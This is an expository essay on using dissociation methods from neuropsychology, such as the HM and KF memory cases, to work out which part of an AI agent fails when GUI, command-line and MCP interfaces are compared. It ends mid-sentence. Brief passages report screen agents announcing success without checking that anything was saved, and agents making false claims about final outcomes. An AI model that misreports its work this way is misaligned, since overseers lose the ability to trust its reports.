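# Dissociation methods for localizing where agentic AI systems fail

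## What a dissociation is, and how an AI agent is put together

A dissociation is a pattern of results in which a system does well on one task and badly on another. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behavior, have used such patterns since the 1950s to argue that the mind has separable parts. If an injury ruins one ability and spares another, the two may depend on different parts. People who test AI agents now reason similarly. An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it observe, remember and act over many steps. When an agent fails, its developers want to know which part to repair.

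The evidence often comes from running one task through two interfaces. An interface is the way an agent receives information about a task and sends back its actions. To edit a drawing, for example, an agent can receive screenshots and move a mouse pointer, or it can type commands to the drawing program and receive text in return. If the agent fails through the screen but succeeds through commands, its vision may be at fault. It may also read the screen well enough but click in the wrong place, lose track of its plan after forty clicks, or run out of the steps that the test allows.

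Real comparisons show this pattern in both directions. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Six agents worked only through the screen (the graphical user interface, or GUI) and four only through a library of ready-made commands for each application (a command-line interface, or CLI). When the task was to draw a four-page diagram in the drawing program draw.io, every CLI agent passed and every GUI agent failed. The GUI runs that the paper describes hit the step limit with most of the pages, labels or connectors missing. When the task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity, every GUI agent passed and every CLI agent failed, because the available commands did not reliably write the labels into the saved project. Neither failure clearly shows a problem with the agents' vision or reasoning.

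### The loop, and what does the work in it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the computer, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run the command that lists the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds, until the model returns a message with no tool request.

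Dividing the cycle into functions helps with diagnosis. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five: perception, memory, reasoning, action, and evaluation and monitoring. A small task from *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all five. An agent has to delete one video, backup_funny_zebra.mp4, from the Movies folder of an Android phone.

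At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ from the phone. For a screen agent, oₜ is a picture of the display; for a command agent, it is whatever text the phone's terminal prints. Perception converts the observation into tokens xₜ = enc(oₜ), the units that a language model processes. The agent then updates its memory, hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where hₜ₋₁ is its memory from the previous step. Its working memory is the context window, the limited stretch of tokens that the model can take in at one call. Its long-term memory consists of the knowledge in the model's weights and any outside store that it can search. The agent uses its memory and the current observation to choose an action, aₜ = π(hₜ, xₜ), where the rule π is called its policy. The action moves the environment from state Eₜ to Eₜ₊₁ = f(Eₜ, aₜ), which yields a new observation. Finally, the agent compares the outcome with the one it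 predicted and replans if the two differ.

On the phone, the screen agent takes seven steps, which include opening the Files app, going through a menu to the Movies folder, searching for the video and confirming the deletion. The command agent takes three steps. It lists the folder, deletes the file and lists the folder again to check the result. Some agents skip this check. Zhou and colleagues found screen agents that made a plausible series of clicks and announced success without confirming that the program had saved anything. Besides using images instead of text, the screen agent has to hold more in memory, because seven screenshots take up more room than three snippets of text, and its seven steps leave more chances for a wrong decision.

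Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It builds the model's context, passes on its actions and determines what the agent remembers. The word has older uses, which de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sorts out. In software testing, a harness is the scaffolding that runs a program under controlled conditions; in machine learning, an evaluation harness runs a system through a set of tasks and grades the results. An agent harness works while the task is still going on. De Macedo sets four conditions for one:

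- a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation;
- an interface through which the model can perceive and alter its surroundings;
- management of what enters and leaves the model's context;
- at least one control, such as a limit or an automatic check, that does not depend on the model's obedience.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists more duties for the harness, including determining where to store the agent's state, how to recover from failures and when to let a run stop.

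The model's own job is narrower: context goes in, output comes out. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents, the control loop has six phases, and only one of them is a call to the model. The other five set up the instructions and tools, build the context, route the model's output to the user or to a tool, collect the tool's result, and test whether the context has outgrown a threshold. (The routing phase goes by the name "Decide", which is confusing, since the choice of action has already happened in the call.)

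Some of the five functions therefore depend on both the model and the harness. For memory, Bolin explains that when a conversation in Codex passes a set number of tokens, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items that represents it. If the agent later behaves as if it had forgotten a file name, the harness may have dropped the name from the shortened version, or the name may still be in the context and the model failed to use it. Perception also involves both, because the harness captures the screenshot and the model interprets it. For action, the model writes "click here" and the harness performs the click. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A bad score alone therefore does not show which of them failed.

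A component is any part of the agent that could in principle fail on its own. Components of the harness are easy to identify because they are pieces of code that an engineer can read and switch off. Components inside the model are much more conjectural. Aghzal and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites and gave it a list of the actions each page allowed. Of the 2,071 actions it produced, 32.6% were not on the list. Most often, the model tried to use an element that suited its plan but was not on the page, such as a search box. This could be called a failure of perception or a failure of planning. The researchers also tried strengthening some parts of the network and weakening others, but this did not settle the question, as the best combination repaired only 8.9% of the errors.

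### Two patients with opposite memory losses

Neuropsychologists could not switch off part of a person's brain to find out what it did, so they had to learn from injuries and operations. Two patients, HM and KF, became the standard examples of how much researchers can learn from such cases.

Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, describe HM as a 29-year-old motor winder whose epileptic seizures had worsened despite heavy medication. As a last resort, the surgeon, Scoville, removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, as far as 8 centimeters back from their tips. Scoville and Milner estimate that this probably destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus on each side. The operation unexpectedly left HM with a lasting inability to commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory, which holds a few items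 for a few seconds, was intact. Short-term memory is usually measured by digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat immediately. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, a philosopher's study of how neuropsychologists argue from such cases, reports that HM's digit span was six forward and five backward.

HM's record is a single dissociation, in which one system does well on one task and badly on another. It was consistent with the leading theory of memory, which held that information reaches the long-term store through the short-term store. According to *Fractionation of human memory*, the most influential version was Atkinson and Shiffrin's 1968 model. On this kind of view, long-term learning requires everything that short-term memory requires plus something more, which HM had lost. But the theory also predicts that a person who loses short-term memory will lose long-term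 learning too.

The results from a patient known as KF contradicted the prediction. *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes him as a man of 28 who had fractured the left rear of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He could almost always repeat a single digit, letter or word. He repeated spoken strings of two digits correctly on 12 of 20 trials, and strings of four digits on 1 of 20.

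Shallice later recalled telling Warrington, when he first heard of KF's case, that it was "theoretically impossible". Before attributing the problem to memory, they tested whether KF was mishearing the digits or having trouble saying them. To check his hearing, they read out lists of 20 digits, one per second, and asked him to tap whenever a particular digit came up. He caught every one, with a single false tap. To check his speech, they let him answer by pointing to digits on a card, and he did no better than when he spoke. His long-term learning was normal. On a standard test of learning word pairs he scored 14.5, against an average of 15.72 for people in their twenties. He learned a list of ten words in 7 rounds, where healthy people took 9 on average, and two months later he could still recall 7 of the ten.

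| Patient | Digit span | New long-term learning |
|---|---|---|
| HM | Six forward, five backward | Could not commit new events to memory |
| KF | Two at best | Normal on word pairs and word lists |

HM and KF together form a double dissociation, meaning two systems, or two states of one system, that show opposite single dissociations. Warrington and Shallice contrasted KF with amnesic patients in general, and Davies pairs him with HM. KF is the stronger evidence against the theory, because his long-term learning continued with very little short-term store for anything to pass through. HM rules out the explanation that memory is one system and that KF failed at digit span only because it is the more demanding test, the first to suffer when the system weakens. HM had a normal digit span but failed at long-term learning, the supposedly easier test. Davies concludes that the pair favored a model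 with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken words.

Later patients showed a pattern similar to KF's. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes JB, a secretary whose verbal span stayed at two or three items after surgeons removed a tumor from the left side of her brain. She still performed normally on tests of verbal long-term memory.

KF's file also contains something very close to an interface comparison. When Warrington and Shallice showed him printed digits instead of reading them aloud, he got two-digit strings right 19 times out of 20, up from 12. Healthy people show the opposite pattern, with a longer span for what they hear than for briefly flashed print. But each printed digit stayed in view for a full second, longer than a spoken digit lasts, which could have helped him. So the researchers flashed whole strings for a quarter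 of a second and made him wait two seconds before answering, and he got all 20 two-digit strings right. This is why the title of their paper specifies *auditory* verbal memory. Testing him only by ear would have suggested a broader loss than he had.

### Teuber's definition and the cognitive one

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, before KF's case, in a discussion of how damage to the temporal lobes affects vision. Such damage impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber thought that even if a patient with this damage could still tell things apart by touch, this would not show that the temporal lobes serve vision and not touch. Both abilities might depend on the same tissue, with vision more vulnerable to damage.

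Karl Lashley's experiments on rats had already shown how this can happen. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. A rat missing a third of its cortex would fail the complex maze and pass the simpler one, but it would be a mistake to look for a separate center for each maze in its brain.

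Teuber's remedy was to ask for the reverse pattern as well. His definition, as Davies sets it out, has three parts:

- Patient A performs normally on Task I and poorly on Task II.
- Patient B performs normally on Task II and poorly on Task I.
- The two patients have lesions in different places.

A's failure on Task II suggests that the task depends on an area that includes the site of A's lesion. B's success on Task II suggests that this area does not extend to B's lesion. B's failure on Task I counts against the idea that A failed Task II only because it was the more complex task. The same reasoning applies to Task I, with A and B swapped. Teuber called a double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof" of specific function, though later psychologists disputed this.

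The researchers who founded cognitive neuropsychology in the 1960s and after kept the first two parts of the definition and dropped the third. Teuber needed the site of the lesion because he wanted to know where in the brain a function sits. Cognitive neuropsychologists wanted to know which components the mind has, wherever in the brain they might be, so they took the two patients' scores as the evidence. HM and KF satisfy both definitions, since HM's lesions lay deep in the temporal lobes on both sides and KF's injury was toward the left rear, but they would count under the cognitive definition even if nobody had known where the damage was.

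Comparisons of AI agents across interfaces mostly follow the cognitive version, because the tester has scores but no lesion site. An engineer can meet a counterpart to Teuber's third condition by disabling a known part of the harness and seeing which tasks the agent does worse on, but a plain comparison of two interfaces does not include that step.

A double dissociation has a crossover if each system also beats the other on its own better task. HM and KF show a crossover, because HM had a much longer digit span than KF, and KF was a much better learner than HM. Without a crossover, different degrees of damage to a single shared resource can sometimes produce a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists call a resource artifact.

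Difficulty is harder to rule out as the explanation when a dissociation runs only one way. Shallice's example, which Davies quotes, is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a patient with weakened reading loses them first, and the pattern gives no reason to propose separate reading systems for common and rare words.

Much of the evidence about agents has this one-way form. Zhou and colleagues ran three models through both interfaces, with these overall pass rates:

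| Model | Through the screen | Through commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |

All three models did much better through the screen than through commands. On web tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 88.2% through the screen and zero through commands. The command interface may simply have been harder for any model to use, so the gap doesn't establish that these models have a weakness specific to planning with commands. Zhou and colleagues give good reason to think the interface was harder. They examined 80 failed runs by their best command agent, which used a fourth model, GPT-5.5, and traced 93.8% of the failures to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. A model that did better overall through commands than through the screen would have been some evidence against blaming difficulty alone, but none of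 the three did.

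## Stating the claim and the assumptions behind it

Consider an invented example, in which a company has 100 expense reports to file. For each report, an agent has to find the amount and date of the expense, choose the right budget category and submit a form in the company's accounting program. The agent can work through the program's screen or type commands to the same program. The company tries one agent built on model A and another built on model B, with the same harness around both, and counts the reports that each files correctly:

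| Model | Through the screen | Through commands |
|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 82 |
| B | 70 | 52 |

These scores form a double dissociation with a crossover, as HM's and KF's do. An engineer who sees A's score of 46 might say that A has a problem with its vision. That claim could mean several things, some of which need much more evidence than others.

### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | Applied to model A |
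|---|---|
| The interface affects success | A files more reports through commands than through the screen |
| A kind of demand is the bottleneck | Reading small print is what holds A back on the screen |
| A named component fails | The part of A that processes images loses the digits |
| That component is separate from the others | It can fail while A's memory, planning and control of actions work normally |

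To show that the interface affects success, the company needs only a fair comparison and enough reports to rule out luck. Even then, the result may hold for one kind of task and not for another. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave six models the same possible actions through either a command line or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a model calls named tools and fills in their arguments. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 through commands and 20.1 through MCP. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it scored 59.5 through commands and 64.4 through MCP. The household result therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-14B is better with commands in general.

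Agents also don't always use the interface that testers give them. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares MCP with commands across seven harnesses and reports that only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. If model A could open a terminal during its screen runs, its score of 46 would partly measure how well it uses commands.

The claim about a bottleneck goes further, because an interface makes several demands at once. To file a report through the screen, A has to read small print, find the right button, click it accurately and keep track of a long series of screenshots. To show that small print is the problem, an engineer would have to enlarge the print, change nothing else and see whether the score rises.

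Shi and colleagues similarly divided each interface into three parts: how it presents the available actions, how the model has to write its choice, and how results come back. They tested all eight combinations at the same points in a task. For Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, the required form of writing alone changed the rate of unusable outputs by 84.4 percentage points. But the effects of the three parts did not simply add up. For Qwen3-14B on WebShop, the interaction among all three changed the system's acceptance rate for readable actions by 37.8 points. A demand that is the bottleneck with one style of feedback can therefore do little harm with another.

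A demand is part of the task, so knowing which demand lowers an agent's score doesn't identify which component of the agent is at fault. If small print lowers A's score, the harness may be shrinking each screenshot before the model receives it, the model may be losing the digits when it converts the image into tokens, or it may be reading them correctly by zooming in but running out of steps. Larger print would raise the score in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

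It is harder still to show that the failing component is separate from the rest. Davies describes a system in which two tasks each use two modules, M1 and M2, but Task I relies more on M1 and Task II relies more on M2. Partial damage to M1 then mainly hurts Task I, and partial damage to M2 mainly hurts Task II. This is a double dissociation, even though neither task has its own module. Filing by screen and filing by command may likewise rely on the same parts of a model to different degrees.

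The purpose determines how far up this scale to go. A company that only wants to choose an interface for model A can pick commands without answering the remaining questions, but an engineer who wants to repair A has to find the faulty component.

### Competence behind a low score

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, explain why a low score is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. They distinguish performance, which is how well a system's behavior meets some standard of success, from competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student who knows the material may panic and fail an exam, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of overlooking side factors that can make a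 competent model fail, and they describe three such factors.

A test can place demands on a model beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by checking which one it assigns the higher probability. Asking also requires the model to make an explicit judgment about grammar, which is a different ability from following the grammar. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Hu and Frank, who found that checking the probabilities directly often gives better results.

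Another is a limit on computation. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big. After more rounds, it favored "glow sticks", the right answer. The model's weights and the question stayed the same.

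The last is interference inside the model. Small networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) can form a general method while they still hold answers memorized earlier in training. These answers disrupt the general method until further training removes them.

Model A's score of 82 through commands is good evidence against the claim that A cannot handle expense reports. A handles amounts and categories well enough to file most reports, and something about using the screen lowers its score. Blaming A's vision can also be too broad, since A may read the receipts correctly but miss the submit button. The 82 could also overstate A's competence. If the command for a new report sets the category to "travel" by default, and most of the expenses are for travel, the category will often be right without A choosing it.

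What counts as a side demand depends on the competence being tested. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being measured. Clicking is auxiliary if the company wants to know whether A understands expense rules, but it is part of the ability being measured if the company wants to know whether A can operate the accounting program and the program has no command line.

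Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that interference may only show that a model's competence is fragile. They answer that researchers can isolate the competent mechanism from the process that disrupts it. This is a good answer for small networks that do modular addition, where researchers have found the mechanism. It helps less with an agent that files expenses, because an engineer would have only the better score as evidence.

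### An intact system and a changed interface

Neuropsychologists keep the tasks fixed and compare people with different brain damage. In a comparison of interfaces, the tester keeps Model A's weights the same in both sets of runs and varies the interface. This is closer to an experiment on healthy people. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) sets out the logic of such experiments. By its definition, two parts of a mental process are modules if each can be changed without changing the other.

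To test whether reading and clicking are modules in model A, an engineer could blur the scanned receipts and, separately, shrink the invisible margin around each button within which a click counts. The engineer would record the share of amounts that A reads correctly, R, and the share of clicks that land, C. If the two are modules, the results should look like this:

| Change | R (reading) | C (clicking) |
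|---|---|---|
| Blurred receipts | Falls | Stays the same |
| Smaller margins | Stays the same | Falls |

Sternberg explains why all four results matter. If blur lowers R and leaves C unchanged, C may be an insensitive measure. The fall in C when the margins shrink rules this out. Shrinking the margins must also leave R unchanged, or there is no evidence that clicking can change without a change in reading.

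Sternberg's method requires that the experimenter's changes affect how well the parts of a process run, without adding, removing or replacing any of them. Blurring a receipt plausibly meets this condition, but comparisons of interfaces usually break it. For example, switching from the screen to commands removes clicking and adds the work of writing commands with the right syntax. Sternberg would call this task comparison, and holds that it usually reveals the parts of a process only with the help of a theory of how people, or here agents, carry out each task. The comparison itself does little to test these theories.

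Research on sleep loss shows how the two methods can disagree. Experiments that varied the parts of a single task indicated that lack of sleep affects how people identify a stimulus, but not how they select a response. Other researchers compared performance across a wide range of tasks and concluded that sleepiness impairs all cognitive functioning. Sternberg suggests that every task may involve some perception, so a purely perceptual problem would look general. An agent that misreads its observations could similarly do badly on tests of memory, planning and action.

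*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on Sternberg's later work, points out that deriving a pattern of data from a theory about modules is different from inferring the modules from the data. Even with a well-designed experiment, neuropsychologists rely on assumptions to make the second inference. Coltheart, in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, reviews four that Alfonso Caramazza proposed in the 1980s and concludes that all remain defensible for human patients. One, fractionation, is that brain damage can impair some components and spare others. The other three are modularity, subtractivity (which Caramazza called transparency) and universality, and each needs re-examining before anyone applies it to agents.

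Subtractivity is the assumption that damage can impair or remove parts of the mind but cannot add new ones. Without it, a patient's behavior might reflect parts that healthy people don't have. For agents, the corresponding assumption is that changing the interface does not add parts either. This assumption is safer for the model itself than for patients, because model A's weights do not change between runs, whereas KF's brain had eleven years to adapt before Warrington and Shallice described his case.

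But an agent also includes its harness, and an interface can add new parts to it. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) describes experiments that held the task, model, starting state and injected failure constant and varied only the interface. When the interface kept a durable record of the work, the rate at which agents recovered from a loss of state rose by 100 percentage points. When it included a verification step, false claims about the final outcome fell by 27.8 points. Some of these features partly took over work the model would otherwise have done. If the accounting program rejects forms with the wrong total when A types a command, but accepts them through the screen, then part of A's 82 is due to the program.

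An agent may also do the task in a different way without gaining any new part. Davies notes that patients sometimes use intact abilities to work around a damaged one, which is consistent with subtractivity. When model A works through commands, it could write a short script that files all the reports in a loop, so it wouldn't have to remember which report comes next. Shi and colleagues found that 94.3% of 2,004 pairs of runs diverged, usually near the start, even though the two interfaces allowed exactly the same actions. Most often the model had chosen a different action, rather than failing to write the same action correctly. A's two scores may therefore measure two different ways of filing expenses.

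### Whether language models have separate parts

Davies defines modularity as the assumption that a system consists of somewhat independent components. This assumption holds for harnesses, but recent studies disagree on whether it holds inside language models.

The strongest evidence in favor comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a near-twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron i, they estimated its contribution as

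aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ,

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the neuron's activity on the two problems and L measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. A neuron scores high if its activity differs between the twins and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with the activity from the twin problems. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Disrupting the language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points elsewhere. Disrupting the physical reasoning neurons lowered it by 16.0 points on other physical tasks and by 4.1 points elsewhere. These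 are opposite dissociations in two altered states of the same model, and the site of each disruption is known, so they come close to what Teuber asked for.

Some of the overlap within domains comes from tasks that are nearly the same, such as arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words. But Han and colleagues found that even quite different tasks in one domain, such as math and computer code, shared more neurons than tasks in different domains. Shared vocabulary could also explain the overlap, since social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects. To check this, Han and colleagues tested GPT-2, an older model that represents word meanings but could not solve the reasoning problems. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

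Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, obtained a more mixed result. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks. Five were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were functional, such as recalling a country's capital. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task almost alone. To test a circuit C, they fed the rest of the network activity from a corrupted version of the problem and computed

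F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀),

where m is the whole model's performance, m₀ its performance when everything is corrupted, and m_C its performance when only the circuit is intact. They took the smallest circuit with F of at least 0.85.

If models had a distinct language system, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections with one another and few with the functional circuits. Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.15 between formal circuits and 0.11 between formal and functional ones, a small difference. The separation was clearer when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits showed the reverse. Han and colleagues object that "functional" combines several kinds of thinking that the brain handles separately. That may explain why functional circuits had little in common, but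 it doesn't explain why formal circuits didn't share more connections.

Finer divisions look less clean. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to give 11 models the symptoms of Broca's aphasia, in which people speak in fragments, or Wernicke's aphasia, in which they speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers switched off attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, until a classifier labeled a model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, as showing one disorder or the other. For the same model and task, the two sets of heads shared a median of 54% of the smaller set. Overall, they shared about three times as many heads as expected by chance. On other prompts, the altered models' language was generally worse, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended disorder.

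That last result may be due more to how the researchers searched than to the models, because they chose each set of heads to change a single answer. They also set the heads' output to zero. Hanna and colleagues warn that this value is unusual for a network, so using it can do damage largely unrelated to the part's function. When the researchers instead added a pattern of activity derived from patients' speech, the classifier found the intended disorder in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. The models represent the difference between the disorders, but apparently not in two separate sets of heads.

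Together, the studies give fair support for the claim that broad domains depend on separate parts of a model, but much less for separate parts within a domain. They all used text, and none tested whether reading a screenshot, remembering earlier steps, planning and placing a click depend on separate parts. An engineer would need to know this to call A's vision a separate component.

### Two models and one architecture

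Universality is the assumption that all normal minds have the same components, though these may work better in some people than in others. It allows psychologists to treat HM and KF as patients with different damage to the same design. Without it, each patient's scores would be evidence only about that patient's mind, and the two cases could not jointly support a single theory of memory.

Models A and B may have different architectures and almost certainly had different training. Their crossover shows that they differ in more than one way, because a single scale of ability cannot account for it. Suppose each model had one level of ability, θ, and a higher θ never lowered the score on either interface. A scores higher through commands, so its θ would have to be higher than B's. But B scores higher through the screen, so its θ would also have to be higher than A's, which is a contradiction.

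This pattern does not show that either model has one part for screens and another for commands. A's developers may have trained it on more terminal sessions, and B's on more screenshots. Each model could still be a single network that is better at the kind of task it was trained on more. Davies quotes an example from Shallice in which two patients have blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the center of gaze but not at 15, and the other shows the opposite pattern. This is a double dissociation, but the cells that serve the two places are not different modules.

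Shi and colleagues found a small crossover of this kind between models from the same family. On WebShop, Qwen3-4B scored 64.1 through MCP and 58.3 through commands, while Qwen3-8B scored 56.8 and 59.5. The larger model's lead through commands is only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-8B through commands, 56.7 to 44.8, but lost to it through MCP, 20.1 to 35.1. Both of these models did worse through MCP, so this is not a double dissociation, but a single scale of ability cannot explain why their order changes with the interface.

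Han and colleagues provide some support for a limited form of universality. The pattern of overlap between tasks was similar across their six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean that every model ranked the pairs of tasks in the same order. Models from different developers may therefore share a broad division between language and kinds of reasoning. The finding doesn't extend to how A and B process images or control a mouse.

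Model B's scores still help diagnose A. They show that the screen is not harder than commands for every model, so the explanation for A's low score must involve A. But comparing runs of A with one known part switched on to runs with it switched off would give better evidence about A's components.

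## Building two interfaces that pose the same task

Model A filed 46 of the company's 100 expense reports through the screen and 82 of the same 100 through commands. This gap is evidence about A only if the task was the same in both sets of runs, and it may not have been. The command for a new report might fill in the date automatically, or the screen runs might have stopped after 30 steps and the command runs after 60.

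Two interfaces are matched if they share a goal, starting state, available information, possible outcomes, budget and scoring. The tester also keeps the model and the rest of the harness the same, and then varies one feature of the interface. For the expense reports, this means:

| Held fixed | In the expense test | How the match can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Both instructions describe the finished report | One instruction names menus and buttons |
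| Starting state | The same receipts and the same empty account | Reports from an earlier run are still in the program |
| Available information | The agent can find every fact it needs through either interface | Only the screen lists the budget categories |
| Possible outcomes | Either interface can produce every correct report | No command attaches a receipt |
| Scoring | One program checks the saved reports | A person judges the screen runs from screenshots |
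| Model and harness | The same weights, settings and memory rules | The command runs use a different agent program |
| Budget | The same limits on steps, tokens and time | One command step does the work of ten clicks |

The tester describes the goal as a final state, such as a saved report with a certain amount, date and category, and writes a script that checks for it. Next, the tester lists the facts and operations that a correct solution requires, and completes the task once through each interface using only what that interface provides. If either interface lacks something required, the tester adds it or drops the task. Every run starts from the same saved copy of the program and its files.

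To build their set of 440 tasks, Zhou and colleagues started with tasks from an earlier benchmark, whose instructions spelled out each step on the screen. They rewrote each instruction to describe only the result, dropped tasks that made sense through only one interface, added others to restore the balance, and inspected the final set by hand.

Some mismatches between the interfaces remained. One task asked for a sphere in the design program FreeCAD, with a radius of 15 mm and the label Planet. On the screen, FreeCAD gives a new sphere the internal name Sphere, and the user changes only the visible label. The command agent had to supply the internal name, which the instruction hadn't mentioned. It chose Planet and failed because the check looked for an object named Sphere. Another mismatch favored the command agents, since only they could inspect saved files through a read-only shell.

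Scoring can also leak information. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on short web-page tasks, such as setting a slider or filtering a table. Some agents received text from the page's underlying structure as well as a screenshot, so the researchers kept the target values out of that structure and removed the labels that programmers add for testing. A person also completed every task twice, and the researchers corrected any tasks that were broken or did not match their descriptions.

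Researchers can easily vary several features of an interface at once without meaning to. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) had a model manage an emulated computer network, either by typing raw commands on each device or by filling in a request for a whole service, which software then carried out. They kept the model, prompt, step limit, retry rules and means of observing the network the same. One task was to add two sites to a customer's live 25-site network, move two and remove one. The agent succeeded in all six attempts with service requests, needing three steps. It failed all six with raw commands, completing about 85% of the connections before it reached the 40-step limit.

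But the service requests also came with automatic checks and a way to undo failed changes, and engineers had already worked out the device commands behind them. Bracciale and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate the effects of these features. The result is a good reason to use service requests, but poor evidence that the model cannot plan, because the requests left it much less to plan.

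### Same information, unequal ease

Two interfaces can contain the same information and still differ in how easily an agent can use it. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon drew this distinction in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer from each everything that the other contains. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy to make from one is also quick and easy to make from the other. XLVIII and 48 are informationally equivalent, but most people find it much easier to multiply with 48.

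Shi and colleagues' comparison of MCP and the command line comes close to isolating ease of use. They generated both interfaces from a single list of operations. Their software translated equivalent calls from either interface into the same internal action, then checked and executed it with the same code. Both interfaces could therefore do the same things.

One WebShop task shows how the two interfaces could still differ in difficulty. The agent had to find a men's dress shirt. Through MCP, it sent the search and completed the task. Through the command line, it put the search phrase in single quotation marks, so the apostrophe in "men's" ended the phrase too early and the software rejected the command. The agent corrected this on its next try, but the run took a different course and ended at the step limit.

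In the tests described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that the required output format greatly changed how often Qwen3-32B gave unusable answers at single points in ALFWorld. But over whole runs, only 5.7% of its attempts through commands failed, compared with 4.6% through MCP, and it scored 73.9 with commands and 78.4 with MCP. Format problems at single points therefore do not translate directly into failed tasks.

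Having to put actions in the required form does lower scores somewhat. In another experiment, after certain errors, Gemini-2.5-Flash committed to an action and then rewrote only its form. Its scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all six combinations of interface and environment.

Two interfaces that are equivalent for a person may not be equivalent for an agent. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) compared sixty kinds of web-page control, such as menus and date pickers, built in plain HTML or with one of eight popular libraries. The tasks and their content stayed the same. Agents succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML and between 68.3% and 86.7% with the libraries. Some libraries added choices to the page's code only after a click, or did not clearly identify a control or its state in the code.

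Gao raised success from 43% to 67% by correcting how the code described the controls, then to 90% by also making choices and states explicit. Changing the visual theme while preserving this structure made almost no difference to agents that read the code.

To diagnose an agent, a tester needs two interfaces that carry the same information but differ in one known respect that makes one easier to use, such as print size. They do not need to be computationally equivalent. If they were equally easy for model A in every respect, A would show no gap between them.

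### States that an agent cannot tell apart

A model cannot always infer information that an interface leaves out. Suppose model A submits an expense report and receives only a message that the connection timed out. A has to submit the report again if the program did not save it, but doing so will create a duplicate if the program saved it before the connection failed.

*Callability Is Not Operability* gives a formal account of such cases. Let h and h′ be two possible histories of a run, Γ(h) what the agent can observe through the interface after h, and S(h) the set of next actions that are safe after h. The interface is operationally ambiguous if

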